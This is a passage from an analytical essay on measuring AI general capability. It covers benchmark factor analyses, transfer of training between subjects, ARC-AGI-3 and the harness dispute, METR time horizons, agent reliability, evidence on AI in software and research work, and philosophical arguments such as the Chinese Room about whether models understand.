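*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and the slope *a* sets how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of one, the expected score is 73% when *C* is one unit above *D* and 88% when it is two units above.

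The formula lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two tests both have a slope of one. An old model scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second, so the second test is two units harder. A new model takes only the second test and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above that test and three units above the old model. We can predict that it would score about 95% on the first test. A computer does this for all the models and tests at once by finding the values that best fit the known scores.

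Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The research organisation Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises each model in one number. Equal steps on the index may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

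### What a common factor can and can't show

Another method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models (the first component), then a second sum that captures the most of what remains. It doesn't assume a single ability. If four tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + 3*r*)/4 of the variation, which is 25% when the tests are uncorrelated and 92.5% when *r* is 0.9.

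In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the average correlation between four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming was 0.90, and the first component accounted for 92% of the variation. The first component's share fell to 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length. Krakauer suggests that models were starting to specialise, some in long searches for a solution and others in broad recall.

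But the last group contained only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would have accounted for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores were. Some of the tests had also become too easy for the best models, and scores correlate less when they are bunched near the top. Earlier analyses also disagree. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions one that found three factors where Ilić had found one, and treats the conflict as a sign that the tests don't cover enough of what models can do.

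A strong common factor also needn't come from a common ability. If three companies spent $2 million, $4 million and $8 million on training, and each put half into mathematics and half into translation, their models would rank in the same order in both subjects, even if training in mathematics did nothing for translation. Real companies similarly spread their spending across subjects, because their customers want models that do many things. A model from 2025 also beats one from 2019 at practically everything. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that computing power and release date push such figures up.

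In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variation across a larger set of more recent tests. The second is much smaller and only borderline significant. Scores on it rise with skill at acting on a computer and fall with skill at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for a "contingent" world, in which developers must pay for each ability separately, over a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability improves everything. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, although they might spend that money even if training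 carried over well from one subject to another.

### Training on one subject and testing another

Correlations can't separate the two possibilities, but experiments can, by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. Early work concentrated on computer code. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared two models with 2.6 billion weights each, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text and code. The second did better on most of the reasoning tasks, though most of the tasks had nothing to do with code. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) lists other studies that found gains, for instance in keeping track of the things a text mentions. It also varies the amount of code while keeping the amount of ordinary text fixed, because replacing text with code may also make a model worse at some tasks.

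Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked the same question about mathematics. They examined more than 20 models that did well in mathematics and found that most had not become better at other things. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone, once by having it imitate correct solutions written by a larger model and once by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reaching the right answer in its own way. The table gives scores in per cent.

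| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics, but imitation made it worse at programming and at following instructions, while reinforcement learning did not. Huan and colleagues found that imitation had changed the probabilities of the model's words much more than reinforcement learning had. Part of the gain outside mathematics may not reflect greater ability. The model had not yet had any instruction training, and its planning score rose about sixfold under either method, so it had probably failed many questions at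 first because it didn't answer them in the required form.

Training on logic can also improve a model's mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a small model only on logic puzzles. The share of hard olympiad-style problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. They attribute the gain to the model learning to join steps that both subjects use, such as computing a value and then verifying it, into longer chains.

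Transfer between fields is mostly one-way, though. According to *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small model's mathematics improved after training in any of four fields, including science and puzzles, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly rose unless it trained on logic and puzzles. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) suggests that later training in a neighbouring field may bring out what a model has already learned, because the first stage of training includes an enormous amount of mathematics, science and code. That stage includes far less abstract logic, so there is less to bring out.

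If that is right, much apparent transfer is the recovery of things the model had already learned, and transfer will be weakest in the unfamiliar subjects where it would be most useful. Results also vary between models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that identical mathematics training changed the performance of a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models in opposite directions on many other tasks. That result fits neither a single underlying ability that lifts everything nor a set of wholly separate abilities, since if abilities were separate, the training should not have affected the other tasks at all.

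### General systems against specialists

For someone choosing a system, whether a general one works as well as a specialized one matters more than how its abilities arose. AlphaFold had no comparable general system with the same data, but developers in a few other fields have tried both kinds.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised programs on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. One handled geometry, and the other, AlphaProof, needed people to translate the problems into the formal language Lean first. Together they solved four of the six problems, taking up to three days on some, and scored one point short of a gold medal. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental OpenAI language model each solved five of the six new problems, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within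 the time allowed to human contestants.

The general models had an extra year of progress behind them, and Google had given its model additional material on mathematical proofs, so their mathematical skill may not have come from general training alone. Still, the result shows that a developer could add this skill to a general model and have it outperform programs built only for mathematics.

Results on the FrontierMath benchmark follow a similar pattern. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, though they suspected that their method overstated the gap. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 98% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. OpenAI sells the same model for writing software and operating computers.

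A general model can overtake a specialised one, as happened in finance. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model whose training text was about half financial documents. GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance, soon outperformed it on several of the same tests, including questions that required calculations from company reports. GPT-4 was probably much larger, so the comparison shows that scale can outweigh specialisation but is weak evidence about models of the same size. Small programs trained for one job, such as picking out company names in a text, still did better than GPT-4.

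Even a general model may divide its work internally. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which some layers contain several smaller networks, the "experts". For each token, a router picks a few experts and leaves the rest idle, which saves computing power. In Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, each such layer had eight experts and the router picked two.

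Goldfeder and colleagues might see this as the internal specialisation they allow for. But the word "expert" is misleading. When Mixtral's developers looked for experts in subjects such as biology or philosophy, they found almost none. The router seemed to respond more to the form of the text, such as the indentation in a computer program. Later designs may divide the work more by subject, but their experts still train together and share the rest of the network. Routing shows that a broad system needn't use all of itself on every task, but not that the system is a bundle of separate specialists.

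### Games without instructions

All of these tests cover subjects that models have studied. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how a system handles something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a collection of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The controls are at most five keys, an undo button and a way to click on a square, and the player has to learn what they do by trying them. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", leaving only basic ideas like objects, symmetry and gravity.

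The score depends on how many actions the system needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more because they require the system to combine what it learned earlier. In a game with five levels, a system that completes only the first three can't score above 40%.

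The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level, so an ordinary person would fail some of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. With the second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. It also kept notes in a shorthand it invented, recording where objects were and which rules seemed to govern them.

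### How much the harness contributed

The harness had been in dispute since the summer. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

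ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of harness. Its standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The other uses memory features provided by the model's developer. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with those features Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning switched off, far more than it scored at full effort without them. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the developer's features to Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%, both on the standard harness, so the choice of harness doesn't explain that difference.

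Some harnesses supply a strategy for particular games, while others give the model more general help. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness of the first kind, which researchers designed after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, because the strategy suited only the first. OpenAI's settings let the model remember what it has already worked out, as any human player does, and contain no strategy for these games. The 99.9% is therefore a reasonable measure of the whole system available to customers, while the 62.7% is better for comparing models.

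The result is harder to explain as retrieval than success in mathematics is, because nobody had written down the rules of the private games and there were no words to look up. This counts against a strict version of the view that models only pass on what people have recorded. But it doesn't fully meet Chollet's standard, because counting moves leaves out what the developers built in beforehand. Astra may have practised on thousands of similar games during training. The foundation made its private games different from the public ones so that such practice would help less, but it believes models had learned the format of its two earlier tests. One of Google's models used the right code for the colours in those puzzles, although nobody had told it the code.

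Astra's way of learning was also expensive. The standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

### Uneven ability

An AI system can still do very well on one test and poorly on another. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, contains 108 jobs on an ordinary desktop computer. In one, the agent must file an expense claim through an old-fashioned website, find the right amount among messy receipts, and notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes the task. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median job. Claude Opus 4.8 did best but completed 20.6% of the jobs. The same model scored 83.5% on a version of the previous OSWorld test, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes.

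The agents could click, type and write code well enough. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on *OSWorld 2.0* with partial credit. Each job has about 27 checkpoints, and an agent with an independent 55% chance at each would almost never pass them all. So Opus 4.8's failures must have clustered in some jobs, while others went well throughout. Some jobs that people find easy were hard for agents.

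These results are from before Astra, and a newer model may do much better. But Astra's record is uneven. TNW reports that in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Astra invented fewer answers than the model before it and did better at long office tasks. It did worse on the company's tests of banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. If one ability governed performance on all these tests, a new model should seldom improve so much on some and decline on others. Developers can still raise the average from one release to the next, which is why a single index predicts scores fairly well, but a buyer who needs a particular skill has to test for it.

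### Findings that would favour each side

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark for something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. Developers, who do know, could remove everything about one subject from the training data of several models, from weak to strong, and then measure how much teaching each model needs to reach a set standard in it. If the stronger models need much less, general training has made them better learners. If they all need about the same amount, the common factor mostly reflects how much developers have spent on each subject.

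Goldfeder and colleagues could welcome the first result, because fast learning is what they want AI to aim for. Their case for specialisation depends on a second experiment. A developer would train a specialist and a general model with the same computing power and data on the specialist's subject, then repeat the comparison with larger models. If the specialist's lead held steady or grew across many subjects, that would support their case. If the lead disappeared, or the general model moved ahead because it had learned something useful from other subjects, there would be little reason to keep building the specialist, except that it may be cheaper to run.

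## Whether systems do whole jobs or only tasks

A general system that matched the specialists at every task might still be unable to do a whole job. Someone who manages rented flats writes advertisements, checks references and books plumbers, and a language model can help with each of these. But she also decides which to do first, remembers that the tenant on the second floor works nights, notices when the plumber hasn't turned up, and answers to the owner if something goes wrong. Nobody gives her this work as separate tasks, so tests made up of such tasks leave it out. So people who expect AI to help workers and people who expect it to replace them can draw opposite conclusions from the same high scores.

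### How errors add up

Suppose a job has 20 steps, a system gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing the job correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is 82%.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 20-step job | Success on a 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
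| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A system that scores 99% on a test of single steps makes a fifth as many errors as one that scores 95%, though the scores look similar. It can therefore do a job five times as long with about the same chance of success.

LeCun and his co-authors applied this reasoning to tokens, but it works better for the steps of a job. An agent that misreads a client's budget at the third step may carry the mistake through every later step. The usual reply is that models correct themselves. If a system gets 95% of steps right and repairs four in five of its errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) supports this reply, attributing the growing length of the tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

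But a system can only repair mistakes it notices. When a coding agent's program fails a test, the agent has reason to look for a bug. If it has built the wrong feature and the feature works, no test will fail. If one mistake in five goes unnoticed in this way, self-correction can raise a system's success rate per step from 95% to at most 99%, and the system will still fail most 100-step jobs.

### METR's time horizons

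METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be before models start to fail. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

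In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

Employers would rarely accept work that fails half the time, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter. The gap depends on how failures are spread over a task. If an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human work and has a 50% horizon of two hours, its 80% horizon is about 39 minutes and its 99% horizon is less than two minutes. METR has not measured 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks, but the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and METR expects similar trends at higher success rates. If so, with horizons doubling every four months, this agent's successors would reach a 99% horizon of two hours in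 about two years.

However, METR's results for GPT-5 don't fit a constant failure rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times, and an agent with an even chance at every task would get six identical results on only about 3% of them. Much of GPT-5's failure must therefore have come from particular tasks it couldn't do, rather than from slips that built up by chance.

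In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the longest tasks in the original set were 16 hours long. Beyond that length there is little data to fit the curve, so a few tasks can change the estimate a lot.

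METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day's work at any job. The people it times are new to each task, like freelancers on their first day, and someone who knows the project would often be faster. Horizons in other fields may differ from those in software by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when it judged their work as a whole. The horizons are strong evidence that AI can take over longer and longer tasks, but they don't measure the parts of the flat manager's job that nobody had written down.

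### Capable but not dependable

Anyone who relies on an agent also wants to know whether it will succeed at the same task again. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The agents answered questions from the GAIA benchmark, which required browsing the web and working with files, and served simulated airline customers in the τ-bench benchmark. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were.

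One of their 12 measures is consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and they average the scores over all tasks. Two agents might both succeed 60% of the time on ten tasks. If the first always succeeds at six tasks and always fails at the other four, its consistency is 1. If the second succeeds in three attempts out of five at every task, its consistency is 0.04. An airline could use the first agent for the six kinds of request it handles and send the other four to its staff, but somebody would have to check everything the second agent did.

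Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability over the 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately with the airline customers and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents usually coped when a tool broke, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they had become no better at identifying their own wrong answers, so users still couldn't tell which answers to check.

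Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. A programmer who reviews an assistant's code catches many of its errors, and they think this is why coding assistants spread despite being unreliable. Their results fit the view that AI helps with tasks rather than doing whole jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor, who both worked on the study, have argued for that view at length. The evidence is fairly narrow, since the study used two benchmarks, one of them reduced to 26 tasks, and only one harness for each. It also lacks a human comparison, and an employer deciding whether to replace a clerk would want to know how often the clerk's answers change from one day to another.

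### Writing more code

Software companies provide some of the best field evidence, because every change to a program leaves a dated record. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues have accepted into the shared code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide changes.

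The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. He et al. attribute only part of that rise to AI, and their main estimate is that it multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used the tools, then kept growing with use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, so most firms should expect smaller gains.

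Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to about 21%, and the median reviewer approved about twice as many changes without writing anything. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how easy the code will be to maintain.

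Within one job, the technology therefore helped developers write more and replaced part of what they did as reviewers. The figures can't show whether the company needed fewer people. At 1.46 times the output, about 68 developers could do the work of 100 if the company wanted no more software than before. If it wanted 50% more, it would need about 103.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how much of the extra code reaches users. They matched AI users with similar developers among more than 100,000 on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total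 use didn't rise. The lack of growth in use is only weak evidence that the new apps are poor, because people have limited time for apps however good they are.

Demirer and colleagues explain the falling numbers by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose AI effort *A* and human effort *H* matter equally. The standard formula for output with that elasticity is

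output = ((*A*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling *A* while *H* stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited *A* raises it by only 26%. As long as people have to decide what to build and whether to release it, better coding tools will soon stop adding much. This is the clearest field result for the view that AI helps with tasks. But the limit depends on which stages still need a person, and in the study by He and colleagues, software largely took over one of those stages, code review, in less than a year.

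Evidence from other kinds of work is less detailed. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted between May and June 2026. At companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the shares by department, from 12% in IT to 3% in manufacturing. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. These answers fit both views, because a firm that gives every accountant an agent and a firm that has dismissed its accountants could both say they are scaling up agents.

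Usage records give more direct evidence of what people delegate to AI. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface followed automation patterns, in which the customer delegates a task instead of working through it with Claude, compared with about 50% of use on the Claude.ai website. This much delegation supports the view that AI replaces human work, but only on individual tasks, and a firm can automate thousands of tasks without automating a whole job.

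### How much AI research AI does

AI companies have published figures on AI's role in their own research, which takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic rated its research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised (AL4). More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check the 26%. The sharp rise is still hard to dismiss if the company used the same method throughout.

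OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That figure measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve, so it isn't equivalent to adding three researchers for each one OpenAI employs. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Agents do seem to have replaced some human help on a small scale. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues with failing experiments, and as attendance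 fell, one team stopped holding them.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a larger part of the job from outside the companies. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about language models' personas, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate credits for the computers that ran its experiments. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

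The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed eleven colleagues beforehand, and nine had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. But the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like those researchers' own, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

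The agents' response to criticism is the most relevant evidence on whether models correct themselves. The agents could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts. It found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and in about 15 rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. The agents could repair a broken program, but when the reviewer pointed out what was wrong with their plan, they added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to start again with better data or a different method.

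Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the drafts, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan are again among the researchers. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness produced nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first setup is a less likely explanation. Newer models may do better. The test is compatible with the companies' figures, because OpenAI claims success only at well-defined tasks under direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that Claude matches skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

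For now, all of this fits an assistant that does a growing share of the tasks while people keep the ones that need judgement. Whether this division lasts depends partly on whether AI can be trained to exercise judgement. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, as they already do with checkable answers in mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't say whether their AI reviewers were that good, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

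## Whether a capable machine understands anything

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested may have failed only because they needed more training in judging research. Some philosophers and linguists would say instead that the agents never understood what their experiments were about. In their view, better performance wouldn't change this, because a system can be competent at a task without understanding anything.

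### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument for this view in his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs". At the time, Roger Schank's group at Yale was writing programs that answered questions about short stories. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program should answer that he didn't eat it, although that isn't stated in the story. Some researchers thought a program that could do this understood the story.

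Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits alone in a room and knows no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing: general facts about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story. A rule book in English tells him which symbols to send back, based only on their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know what any of the writing means, or even that he is answering questions. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, so Searle infers that the computer doesn't understand the story either. The argument applies whatever rules the book contains, so he concludes that running a program, however good, can never be enough for understanding.

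According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not know what a single symbol meant. But this assumes that if anything inside the man understood Chinese, he would know. If we asked him in Chinese what happened to the hamburger in a Chinese story, the memorised rules would produce a sensible answer, even though he would say he had no idea if we asked in English. Searle found it absurd that one man could contain a subsystem that understands Chinese and another that understands English, but his opponents don't share that intuition.

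The intuition is also about something no person could do. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one operation a second, the man would need more than 6,000 years per token. We have no experience of anything like this, so our feeling that nothing in the room understands may not be reliable. Searle could answer that speed is irrelevant, but even if he is right, that doesn't make the intuition more reliable.

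The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its word for "hamburger" has some connection with hamburgers. Searle answers that he could do the computer's job in the robot too. The camera's signals would reach him as more symbols, and some of the symbols he sent out would move the robot's arms without his knowing it. He also points out that the robot reply gives up the claim he was attacking, because it grants that handling symbols isn't enough by itself.

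### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned that concession into a research problem, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He gave the example of trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks English might manage it, as codebreakers do, by comparing the patterns with a language and a world they know. Someone with no first language would go from one meaningless string to the next forever.

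His solution was to connect some words directly to things through the ability to recognise them. Other words can then get their meaning by combining these. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. A machine could meet this standard. Many current models train on pictures as well as text, and testers can check whether they can recognise zebras. Some researchers, however, think meaning also requires bodily experience.

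### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) made a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The argument grew out of a 2018 Twitter dispute over whether a system can learn meaning from form alone, that is, from the marks or sounds of language. *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts the dispute.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at statistics and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

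The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a catapult that throws coconuts, the octopus can reply with the kind of praise B used to send, and A may be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick and no earlier exchange resembles this one.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey by them, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn this relation. Bender has since said more simply that to understand is to map language to something outside language. In one of Bender and Koller's examples, a system trains on all the Java programs on GitHub but never sees one run. They argue that it may learn to write programs that look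 right, but it can't learn what they do.

The bear example is a poor guide to how today's models perform, because the octopus overheard only two people, while language models train on the writing of millions, many of whom have described bears, sticks and weapons. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* argues that models cope without being in a situation because the patterns they learn come from people who were in one, and are tied to how those people made sense of it.

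Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, calls the octopus argument a version of the Chinese Room and objects that such arguments assume what they are supposed to prove. This is a fair criticism of the definition. If understanding means mapping language to something outside it, then a system with access only to language cannot understand, but only people who accept that definition have to accept the conclusion. Developers have also stopped training models on form alone. A model that learns from photographs, or from whether its code passes a test, gets some of what the Java system lacked.

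### Meaning as a role, and understanding as a working model

Barenholtz (2026), in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, defends nearly the opposite view. He says that a word inside a language model is defined only by its position relative to all the others, and that this is enough for the model to learn to talk. Philosophers have a more moderate version called conceptual role semantics. On this view, the meaning of "aunt" depends on its links with "mother", "sister" and "niece" and on the inferences those links allow. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models probably capture important parts of meaning in this way. Conceptual role semantics is an attractive account of words such as "if" and "justice", which don't name anything we could point to.

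However, the relations between words don't fully determine what the words refer to. Suppose a reader who has never seen a town or a hand reads a long description of a town, full of lefts and rights. The description also fits the town's mirror image if "left" and "right" swap meanings. Adding that most people write with their right hand doesn't help, because mirror-image people would fit that too. Somebody eventually has to show the reader which side is which.

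One response is that speakers can borrow a connection to the world from other people. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other speakers could tell them apart. A language model might borrow reference from the people who wrote its training text. But reference borrowed this way wouldn't show much understanding, since Putnam's word referred to elms even though he knew little about them.

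We usually want someone who understands turbines to be able to answer a new question about them, which the translator of the turbine paper couldn't do. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, an early version of the world model. On this account, a system made of any material would understand turbines to the extent that it could work out what would happen to a different blade. Researchers can test for this ability, whereas they can't test Searle's conclusion.

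### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Correct answers to questions can be misleading evidence of understanding. In the early 1900s a retired teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, showed German audiences a horse called Clever Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. In an example from *The math-solving horse who fooled scientists still haunts AI research* (Toohey, 2026), Hans was asked for the date of the Friday after Tuesday the eighth and tapped 11 times. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a vet and a circus manager, found no trickery.

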